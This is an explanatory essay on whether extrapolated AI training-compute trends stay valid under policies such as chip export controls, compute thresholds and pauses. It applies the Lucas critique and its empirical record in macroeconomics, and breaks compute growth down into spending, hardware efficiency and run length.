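# Do AI compute extrapolations hold once policy acts on them?

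## Compute trend lines and the policies that rely on them

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the computing power used to build and run a system. Developers have trained each generation of leading models with far more compute than the last, and the growth has been steady enough for forecasters to plot it as a line and extend it into the future. Governments and policy researchers use these extrapolations when they restrict chip exports, decide which models to regulate, or weigh a pause in AI development. These policies aim to change how much compute people can buy or use, so the trend may not continue once they take effect.

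### Measuring compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs now take more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

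Some developers publish the figure for their models. Where they do not, outsiders have to work it out, and many forecasts rely on the estimates of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that database, describes two main methods. One counts the operations from the design of the model. Running a piece of training data through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working back from the error to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again. That gives a rule of thumb for language models:

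training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model it released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The rule gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and a utilisation rate. The utilisation rate is needed because chips in a large training run typically achieve only 30–50% of their peak speed. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

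A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute when it is released. Epoch AI's *AI Models* sets the cutoff at the top ten. The compute needed to qualify therefore rises every year, and a frontier model from 2020 would be small today.

Adding up a company's or country's computing capacity requires a different unit, because chips vary so much. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates are specifications, and actual performance can be much lower.

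### Fitting the line

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. The analyst therefore takes the logarithm of each model's training compute, sets it against the model's release date, and finds the straight line that fits best:

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

C is training compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, and a and b are the numbers to estimate. With a slope of b, compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Epoch AI's slope for the largest language models is 0.7, so their training compute grows by a factor of 10⁰·⁷, or about 5, each year and doubles every 5.2 months.

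Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty in the slope by resampling the data. They draw a new set of models at random from the original one, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, then refit the line. They repeat this many times, and the middle 90% of the slopes forms the 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI applied this procedure to 38 large language models and estimated that the length of training runs grew 1.4× a year, with a confidence interval of 1.3× to 1.5×.

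The only explanatory variable in the equation is the date, although chip prices, company budgets, investors' hopes and government rules all contribute to the growth. Economists call this a reduced-form relationship, meaning one fitted to past data without modelling the decisions that produced those data.

The method has worked well over a few years. In its analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute later record-holders would have used if growth had been 4× or 5× a year. The projection for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, was 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The projection for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, was 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵, and Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This test is a little generous, because the growth rates came partly from the models they were supposed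 to predict. Pre-GPT-3 data alone would have suggested anything from about 3× to 7× a year. The trend still holds for a later model, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Its training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3.

The slope depends on the analyst's choices. In the same 2024 analysis, a single line through all frontier models since 2010 rose by 5.3× a year. A fit with a structural break, a date at which the slope changes, matched the data clearly better and put growth after 2018 at 4.2× a year. That fit excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose training used unusual amounts of compute on simulated games. Including them lowered the estimate of recent growth to 3.3× a year. Over five years, compute would grow 390-fold at 3.3× a year and 4,200-fold at 5.3×.

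Epoch AI also could not say why growth had slowed. It suggested, with little confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. A fitted line can show that growth changed around 2018, but not what would make it change again.

### Growth rates as of November 2026

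Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the current headline figures. Three of them matter most for policy.

| Series | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Single training runs of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Chip sales | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
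| Performance per dollar | Computing power that an average dollar of chip spending buys, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The training-compute series follows the five largest language models at any given time, and its 90% interval is 4× to 6×. It describes individual models, so it doesn't measure how many such models there are or how much compute goes into running them for users.

The chip sales data cover the main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales grew about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had total capacity growing by 3.3× a year since 2022. The two figures are consistent because the earlier one measures all existing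 chips rather than new sales, and it includes the 2023 boom. The sales figures also include chips not yet installed.

Performance per dollar is the combined computing power of the chips bought in a quarter divided by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to only 12 quarters, ending in late 2025, and the interval for annual growth is wide, from 36% to 66%. Hardly any of those quarters were close to the average. Performance per dollar rose 23% from 2023 to 2024, then 91% from 2024 to 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. A trend line fitted to the data only through mid-2024 would have shown growth of 6% a year.

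The training-compute series has the worst data problem, because the companies with the largest models mostly don't disclose their numbers. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4, one of the most important points on the chart, is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For some other models, Epoch AI has had to infer compute from test scores, based on how much compute models with similar scores had needed.

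That last method can overestimate a newer model's compute. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, improves over time, so a newer model may score well because its developers found better methods rather than because they used more compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

If the trend line ran through just two models six years apart and the true growth rate were 5× a year, overestimating the later model's compute threefold would raise the estimated rate to 6×, and overestimating it by a factor of 31 would raise it to nearly 9×. With dozens of models, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction among the newest models do not, and the least is known about those models. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier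 models is limited after early 2025. The 5× figure is therefore well founded for 2020 to 2024 but much less certain for the last year and a half. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) called on companies to fix this by publishing the training compute of each model, which they already know.

At least one sign suggests that the recent pattern is less regular. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the long first phase of training. OpenAI was short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve its models. The industry trend is made up of such choices, though one company's choice does not overturn it.

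### Export controls, thresholds and pauses

Export controls prohibit the sale of certain goods to certain countries without a government licence. In October 2022 the United States applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China, and to equipment for making such chips, to limit the compute available to Chinese developers. It has revised the rules several times since.

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

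Pauses would temporarily stop some kinds of AI development. In the best-known proposal, an open letter from March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A compute cap is a similar policy that would set a legal maximum on the size of training runs or computing clusters.

### Three uses of a trend

People who work on these policies put trend lines to three different uses, often within the same document.

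The most modest use of compute trend lines is to forecast what will happen if policy stays as it is. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates the number of models that will pass existing thresholds, so that regulators can hire enough staff and avoid burdening too many developers. Its median estimate is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). This kind of forecast assumes only that whatever has driven growth so far will keep doing so. But the 5× trend starts in 2020, before the chip controls and the AI Act, so it averages over several sets of rules rather than reflecting current policy alone.

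Forecasting the effect of a new policy is harder because it requires a policy counterfactual, an estimate of what would happen under different rules. Past data show only what happened under the rules in force at the time. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) used current trends as a baseline to estimate how export controls would affect developers stuck with older chips. He calculated that by 2027 training would cost them roughly ten times as much. The gap grows because hardware improvements compound. At Epoch AI's present rate of 1.49× a year, someone who could buy only today's chips at today's prices would after five years pay about seven times as much as everyone else for the same compute. Scharre stated that his figure assumed controls that stayed at the same technical level and were "maximally effective". His calculation uses the trend for the pace of hardware improvement,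 but the trend can't be used to predict whether buyers will find ways around the rules, or whether chip designers will keep improving their products at the same pace after losing a large market.

Choosing a policy requires such a forecast for every option, together with a view of which outcome is best. With a compute threshold, for example, a fixed number that covers a handful of models today will cover many more later if training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A government could accept the growing caseload, raise the threshold from time to time, or tie it to the largest training run of the day. The extrapolated counts aren't enough to decide between these options because they leave out how developers would respond to the threshold. A developer who expects burdensome duties at 10²⁶ FLOP has a reason to stop just below it.

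Of these uses, a fitted line best supports forecasting under unchanged policy, given the record since 2020. The other two are open to an objection that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976, when governments were managing economies using relationships fitted to past data. He argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, and that the fitted relationships can change as a result.

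## The Lucas critique and its record in macroeconomics

By the early 1970s, economists were advising governments using large econometric models, which combined fitted equations for spending, investment, wages and prices. These models forecast the next few quarters well. Economists also used them to simulate policies that no government had tried, and in those simulations a country that accepted permanently higher inflation could have permanently higher output. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas praised the forecasts but rejected the simulations, arguing that a model could track the economy closely under one policy and still give no useful information about another.

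### How coefficients come to depend on policy

Lucas wrote the standard model as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x is policy (tax rates, government spending, interest rates), and ε is random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ is the coefficients economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put a new path for x into the equations and calculate y, keeping θ fixed.

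Lucas's objection starts from the decisions that the coefficients summarise. A firm will use a machine for years, so its decision to buy one depends on the prices and taxes it expects over that time. Households likewise spend according to the income they expect.

Expectations depend in turn on how the government usually acts. Lucas represented this with a policy rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

The parameters in λ describe the rule, such as how much the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by a percentage point, and η covers unsystematic departures from it. People who live under a rule for some time learn roughly what to expect. If the rule changes and they notice, their expectations change, then their decisions, and then the coefficients that summarise those decisions. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ). A new rule affects the economy directly, through different taxes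 or interest rates, and indirectly, through different coefficients. A simulation with fixed coefficients includes only the direct effect. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

The easiest step in Lucas's argument to dispute is that changing a policy rule changes people's expectations. Lucas relied on rational expectations, John Muth's assumption that people's forecasts match, on average, what the policy rule produces. If people expected next year's inflation to equal last year's, whatever the central bank did, a new rule would not change the coefficients.

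The trend line for training compute has the date as its only explanatory variable, so it can't represent even the direct effect of a new rule. Its slope results from developers' decisions to buy chips and build data centres, and those decisions plausibly depend on the rules developers expect.

Lucas claimed little originality for the argument. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had distinguished relationships by their "autonomy", the degree to which they would survive changes elsewhere in the economy. His colleague Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a driver who can learn exactly how a car's speed depends on the throttle on a flat, dry road. That knowledge won't help once something in the engine changes. In 1953 Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas credits, gave the example of a monopolist. As long as the tax on its product stays the same, the firm can find its most profitable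 output from past experience alone. To choose well under a tax it has never faced, it needs to know the demand for its product and its own costs.

In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz defined a relationship as structural only with respect to a particular set of changes, so an equation that reliably predicts the effect of one policy may not do so for another.

### The Phillips curve

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. A. W. Phillips documented a version of it in 1958, using British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the pattern could not last if a government tried to exploit it, because people would come to expect the inflation.

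Lucas derived this result from a problem that every seller faces. When the price of a seller's product goes up, either demand for that product has risen or all prices have. Only a rise in demand for the product is a reason to produce more, and the seller can't immediately tell which has happened. In logarithms, so that differences are approximately percentages, the price in market i is:

pᵢ = P + zᵢ

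P is the general price level and zᵢ is the part specific to that market. From past experience, sellers expect the general price level to be Pᵉ. It varies around that expectation with variance σ², while the local part varies with variance τ². After seeing the price of their own product, their best estimate of the general price level is a weighted average:

estimate of P = (1 − k) × pᵢ + k × Pᵉ, where k = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

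If general prices are usually predictable and local ones are not, k is close to 1 and sellers treat most of a surprise as local. They then produce more than normal, by β percent for each percent by which their own price seems to have risen relative to others. In the average over all markets the local parts cancel, which leaves:

output above normal = kβ × (P − Pᵉ) = kβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

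So output responds only to inflation that people did not expect.

Suppose that σ² and τ² are equal, so that k is 0.5, and that β is 1. In the years for which an economist has data, inflation averages zero and people expect zero. Output is 1% above normal in a year when prices rise 2%, and 1% below normal when they fall 2%. The economist fits a line with a slope of 0.5 and predicts that 5% inflation would raise output by 2.5%, so the government adopts a policy of 5% inflation.

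| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output according to the fitted line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year in the data | 0% | 0% | Normal | Normal |
| First year of the new policy, unannounced | 0% | 5% | 2.5% above normal | 2.5% above normal |
| Later years, once people expect 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% above normal | Normal |
| Sudden return to stable prices | 5% | 0% | Normal | 2.5% below normal |

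The prediction holds only in the first year. To get the extra output again, the government would have to raise inflation to 10% while people expected 5%, then to 15% while they expected 10%, and this would stop working once people came to expect the acceleration too. An economist who refitted the line to the years of 5% inflation would find the same slope of 0.5 but an intercept 2.5 percentage points lower.

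The slope can change as well. If the new policy makes prices less predictable and σ² triples, k falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Sellers who have often mistaken general inflation for local demand react less to any price increase, and the fitted slope halves. Lucas had tested the theory in 1973 by checking this prediction against data from several countries.

He also explained why the large models seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps. Modellers had tested the theory by adding the coefficients on current and past inflation. If the sum was not zero, they concluded that permanent inflation would permanently raise output. Suppose that inflation in the data tended to persist, with 60% of any rise carrying over into the next year. People who knew this would subtract 60% of last year's inflation from this year's to find the surprise. In the example above, the fitted coefficients would be 0.5 on current inflation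 and −0.3 on last year's, which sum to 0.2. The model would predict a permanent output gain of 1% from 5% inflation. That prediction would be wrong because the coefficients reflect how inflation behaved under the old policy, and the true long-run gain would still be zero.

US events were consistent with this. Lucas observed that fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

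### What the argument leaves open

The critique is compatible with forecasting under an unchanged policy rule, and Lucas thought it had only occasional importance for short-term forecasts. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors all went in the same direction, so they could follow gradual changes in people's behaviour without explaining them. But he warned that some policies change the coefficients immediately. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people keep spending about as much as before even though they have less income, so a model that predicts they will cut back will be wrong at once.

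The argument also doesn't establish the size or direction of the error, which have to be worked out for each policy. Lucas did so for the investment tax credit, which refunds part of what a firm spends on equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect with a model in which firms treated every tax change as permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit temporarily, to stimulate investment in recessions.

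The difference is large under Lucas's assumptions of a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation. Using a $100 machine for a year costs a firm $14 in capital costs and $15 in depreciation, or $29 in total. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of new machines to $90 this year and every year after, so the annual cost falls by a tenth, or $2.90.

Suppose the credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. A firm that buys during the credit year pays $90, and by the end of the year the remaining 85% of its machine is worth $85, because new machines cost $100 again. The year's use therefore costs the firm only $17.60. In an ordinary year the cost is $30.70, since the credit may return and reduce the value of machines that firms already own. The difference is $13.10, about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent credit, and investment responds in proportion. Lucas assumed that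 firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, which exaggerates the ratio, but he still thought the true effect could be several times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate. The fitted relationship understated the effect of the policy in this case, unlike the Phillips curve, which had exaggerated the usefulness of inflation.

Lucas believed that economists could predict how coefficients would change only when people understood the new rule. If a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, the public learns the pattern slowly and unevenly, and Lucas saw no way to forecast the response. The United States has repeatedly revised its chip export controls, so they partly fit this description.

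Whether a particular relationship will break is therefore an empirical question, as Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1981. For a modest change in the rule, the break is approximately:

change in coefficient ≈ change in rule × sensitivity of the coefficient to the rule

A fitted relationship can look stable because policy hardly changed or because the coefficient hardly depends on policy. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) varied how much a central bank raises interest rates for each point of inflation, from 1.1 points to 2.5. The coefficient linking this period's output to the last period's fell from 0.92 to 0.91 in a model where people looked ahead only moderately, and from 0.65 to 0.43 in one where they looked ahead much more.

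### Early tests

To test the critique, economists looked for times when policy had changed and checked whether fitted relationships had changed too. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the standard concept, super exogeneity, in *Exogeneity* (1983). In an equation that uses the interest rate to explain how much money people hold, for example, the interest rate is super exogenous if economists can estimate the equation without modelling how the rate is set, and if the coefficients stay the same when the way it is set changes. The critique then doesn't apply to that equation for those changes.

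To run the test, the economist first fits an equation for the interest rate and confirms that this equation changed during the period, then checks whether the money equation stayed constant throughout. If people's money holdings depended on forecasts of future interest rates, a change in how rates behave should have altered the money equation too.

Carlo Favero and Hendry used this approach on American money demand in 1992 and concluded that the critique did not apply to their equation. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reached the same conclusion for British money demand. They also checked the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay, and found virtually no empirical support for the critique.

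That result is striking for such an influential paper, but part of the explanation is that few economists had tested the critique. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) cites the same survey as evidence that careful formal tests were hard to find.

### The Federal Reserve after 1979

The best opportunity to test the Lucas critique came in October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its procedures to bring down inflation. Economists have since described the Fed's behaviour with a Taylor rule, an equation in which the interest rate depends on inflation and on how far output is from its normal level. John Taylor estimated that the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 percentage points for each extra percentage point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 from 1987 to 1997.

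Estrella and Fuhrer, who published a later version of their study in 2003, tested whether the rest of the economy had changed when the Fed's rule did. They used quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997. One of their models was purely backward-looking, the kind Lucas had warned against. In it, inflation depended on its own past and on past output, and output depended on its own past and on past interest rates. They estimated this model once with the same coefficients throughout and once with different coefficients before and after 1979, then compared how well the two versions fitted. Both versions let the Fed's rule differ between the two periods.

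The extra flexibility helped little. If the coefficients had been constant, an improvement at least as large would have occurred by chance 35% of the time. Allowing further breaks in 1982 and 1987 lowered the figure to 19%, still well above the 5% that economists usually require. Two forward-looking models, the type meant to withstand the critique, failed the same test.

The backward-looking model did less well when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of choosing one in advance. They found it in the second quarter of 1983, and a break that large would occur by chance alone only about 2% of the time. This is moderate evidence of instability, at a date when people might well have been adjusting to the Fed's new behaviour. But a break test can't establish the cause, and much else changed in the American economy in the early 1980s.

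In a 2005 journal article, Rudebusch asked what economists should expect to find if Lucas were right. He simulated economies in which people had rational expectations and the central bank changed its rule halfway through, by roughly as much as the Fed had. Each simulation produced 120 quarters of data under each rule. He then fitted a backward-looking model and applied a Chow test, which checks whether fitting an equation separately before and after a given date improves on a single fit by more than chance would allow.

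In these simulations the critique was true by construction, yet the test usually failed to detect it. The test typically showed a break in about 6% of the 5,000 runs for each combination of model and rule, compared with the 5% expected when there is no break. The highest rate for any combination was 15.8%, which rose to 45% when Rudebusch doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, to a level he considered fairly extreme.

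This might only mean that the Chow test is weak. Rudebusch answered that the coefficients had barely moved. He compared the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a common measure of inflation's persistence, averaged over all 5,000 runs to remove most of the noise. That sum differed between policy rules by only 0.04 in his moderately forward-looking model and by at most 0.18 in the others. He concluded that the Fed's change had been too small, given how the economy worked, to do much damage to backward-looking models. He added that a model that had survived past changes might still fail under a policy rule outside historical experience.

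Rudebusch's simulations left out two effects that could have made the damage larger. First, he excluded changes in the equations' constant terms, such as those that would follow from a lower inflation target. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, the constant is what changes when prices stay as predictable as before. Second, he had to alter the Fed's estimated rules because his method could not handle a rule that raises interest rates by less than inflation rises. Under such a rule, higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. He therefore raised the early response to inflation to 1.1.

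### Could the tests have detected a break?

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, restore the weak early response to inflation, setting it at 0.4 before the policy change and 1.5 after. Under the weak rule, expectations of higher inflation can be self-fulfilling, and many paths for the economy are consistent with rational behaviour. Switching to the stronger rule therefore has large effects. In their simulated economy, a measure of inflation's persistence fell from 0.69 to 0.29.

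The switch also made the economy less volatile, and random errors in the fitted output and inflation equations shrank by more than half. The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large before and after a break, and it is much less able to detect a break when they are not. Lubik and Surico therefore repeated the test with corrections for the change in volatility. They ran 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters before the switch and 61 after.

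The table compares how often the tests found the breaks in the two simulation studies. The corrected figures come from a version of the test that rescales the data by the size of the errors in each period.

| Simulation | Output equation | Inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, Chow test | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Lubik and Surico, Chow test | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test | 17% | 45% |
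| Lubik and Surico, corrected test, with a strong response to inflation both before and after | 16% | 23% |

Even the corrected test missed more than half of the breaks in the inflation equation and most of those in the output equation. Lubik and Surico suggested that the change in policy may have had little effect on the output equation.

Lubik and Surico's results also weaken one of Rudebusch's arguments. He had pointed out that the usual tests were strong enough to detect a change in the Fed's rule. In their simulations, the Chow test detected that change 91% of the time but almost always missed the resulting changes in output and inflation. A test that reliably detects a new policy can therefore still miss people's response to it.

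Lubik and Surico (2010) then turned to actual US data from 1960 to 2005. They found no break in the output or inflation equations using the Chow test, but found breaks in both using a test that corrected for changing volatility. The most likely break dates were 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, while the most likely date for the change in the Fed's rule was 1980. Lucas would have predicted this order, although, as with Estrella and Fuhrer's result, the timing doesn't prove that monetary policy was responsible.

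A similar doubt applies to the money demand studies. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy to which the critique applied and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's simulated economy and policy rules were unrealistic, so the result may not apply exactly to American data.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated two variables that depended on each other's past values. Halfway through 120 observations, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking them to past values. Policy advice based on the old coefficients would then have been badly wrong, but his test detected the break less than 25% of the time. The test relied mainly on changes in the variables' long-run averages, which stayed the same.

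Hendry argued from this that the critique does not explain why forecasts fail. Large forecasting errors come mainly from shifts in averages, which are easy to see, while changes in people's responses can go unnoticed. He also cited Ericsson and Irons's survey as evidence that the critique rarely matters in practice. But his simulation makes such surveys less persuasive, because studies using tests like his would often have reported stability even if responses had changed. And a shift in an average can itself be a Lucas effect, as when people come to expect 5% inflation.

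The evidence on both sides is therefore weaker than it first seems. Many backward-looking equations remained useful after 1979, so it is hard to defend the strongest reading of Lucas, that any new policy makes fitted relationships worthless. But the failure to find breaks is much weaker evidence about whether people's behaviour had changed. It is weaker still for compute, where the data series are shorter. Estrella and Fuhrer had 128 quarters of data, compared with the 12 behind Epoch AI's trend in chip performance per dollar.

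### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims raised a different objection in 1982. Lucas had compared one permanent rule with another, but governments seldom adopt a new rule for good. People know this from having seen policy tighten and loosen, and they give some probability to each. On this view, as Rudebusch describes it, an apparently new rule is often just another policy from the range people already expected. Past data then include their responses to similar policies, so a fitted relationship can predict their response to the next one.

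A variant of the Phillips curve example shows this. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of 5% inflation and a 90% chance of none. People know these odds, so they always expect 0.5% inflation. With the slope still at 0.5, output is 2.25% above normal in the inflationary years and 0.25% below in the others. A line fitted to those data correctly predicts the effect of another inflationary year. If the government instead decided to have 5% inflation every year, the line would predict the same gain each time, but the gain would disappear as people learned that the odds had changed.

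So the effects of 5% inflation this year are predictable only if people see it as normal variation rather than a new regime. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha later used this distinction to define modest interventions, which are too small by past standards to make people revise their view of how policy is made.

Sims's point also creates a difficulty for Lucas's own method. If people know that rules can change, it is inconsistent to assume they treat each rule as permanent until it is replaced. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that Lucas and Sargent's approach to evaluating policy is vulnerable to the Lucas critique for this kind of reason.

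This protects a forecaster less when the policy is more unusual. Chip companies and AI developers have already been through several revisions of the export controls and presumably expect more, so their response to another small revision may resemble their past responses. A compute cap would be new to them, so data on past growth would not include their response to one.

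## The decisions behind the growth rate

Training compute grows because investors supply money, chip designers improve their products, and developers choose how to use the chips they have. Most policies act directly on only one of these decisions. A policy's effect on the trend depends on how much of the growth comes from that decision and how people adjust the others in response.

### Splitting up the growth

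One way to split the growth is into money and what the money buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5× a year, while performance per dollar rises 1.49×:

growth in training compute ≈ 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2× a year

This is close to the measured rate of 5×. On a logarithmic scale, money accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for about a quarter.

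The agreement may be partly luck. The two series cover different periods, and the performance series averages over all AI chips sold, including many that never train a frontier model. Older figures agree less closely. Epoch AI found that costs rose 2.4× a year for models released from 2016 on, and elsewhere it has used 1.35× a year for performance per dollar. Their product is 3.2×, well below the 4.2× growth it measured after 2018.

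The other split uses the physical factors in the hardware method of estimating training compute. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. These multiply to 3.6×, less than the overall trend, because each series is missing data for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilisation seemed to improve by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had data on it.

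The first split should not include run length as a separate factor, because cost already accounts for it. Epoch AI counts the part of the cluster's cost that falls within the training period, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much.

Developers also decide how much of their compute goes into the final training run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, a developer that can't buy more chips could make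 its largest run several times bigger by cutting back on experiments. A limit on chip purchases might therefore take a year or two to show up in the training-compute series.

| Part of the growth | Who decides | Policies that act on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Developers, their investors and cloud companies | Taxes, compliance costs, building permits, caps on cluster size |
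| Performance per dollar | Chip designers and manufacturers | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Length of the run | Developers | Pauses, compute thresholds, caps on training compute |
| Share of compute in final runs | Developers | Thresholds and caps that count only the final run |

A small number of companies make the spending decisions. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A change of plan at one of them could visibly affect the world total.

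### How long a training run can usefully last

The growth in run length probably can't continue for long, whatever governments do. A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year and hardware by a factor h, a run of L years achieves a result proportional to:

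L × (g × h)^(−L)

The first term is the gain from more training time, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The result is largest when L = 1 / ln(g × h). With Epoch AI's values of g = 3 and h = 1.35, the best length is about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If the longest training runs kept lengthening at their recent rate of 1.4× a year, they would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

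The limit on training length depends on policy. If export controls kept a developer's chips from improving, h would be 1 and the best length would rise to 10.9 months, because waiting would bring better methods but no better hardware. The developer would recover some of the lost compute by training for about a quarter longer. An analyst who assumed the old limit would miss this, which is the same kind of error as in Lucas's example of a simulation that keeps the coefficients fixed.

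### A small model of the developer's choice

A simple model helps to separate two effects that policy can have on a trend line. It is only illustrative, and its parameters are assumptions. A developer chooses an amount of compute K to maximise its profit:

profit = B × K^a − p × (1 + t) × K

B is how valuable compute is to the developer, p is the price of a unit of compute, and t is the extra cost that policy adds, as a fraction of the price. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of compute is worth less than the one before. The developer buys until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs, which gives:

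K = (a × B / (p × (1 + t)))^(1/(1 − a))

With a at 0.5, K is proportional to the square of the ratio of value (B) to cost. If the price of chips falls by a factor of 1.49 each year, that alone raises K by 1.49², or about 2.2×. To match the observed growth of 5× a year, B must also grow by about 1.5× a year, which raises K by another 2.25×. Spending then grows 3.4× a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5×.

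If the government adds a constant 25% to the cost of compute, K falls to 1/1.25², or 64%, of what it would have been. But B and p change at the same rates as before, so K still grows 5× a year, and the developer reaches each level of compute about 3.3 months later.

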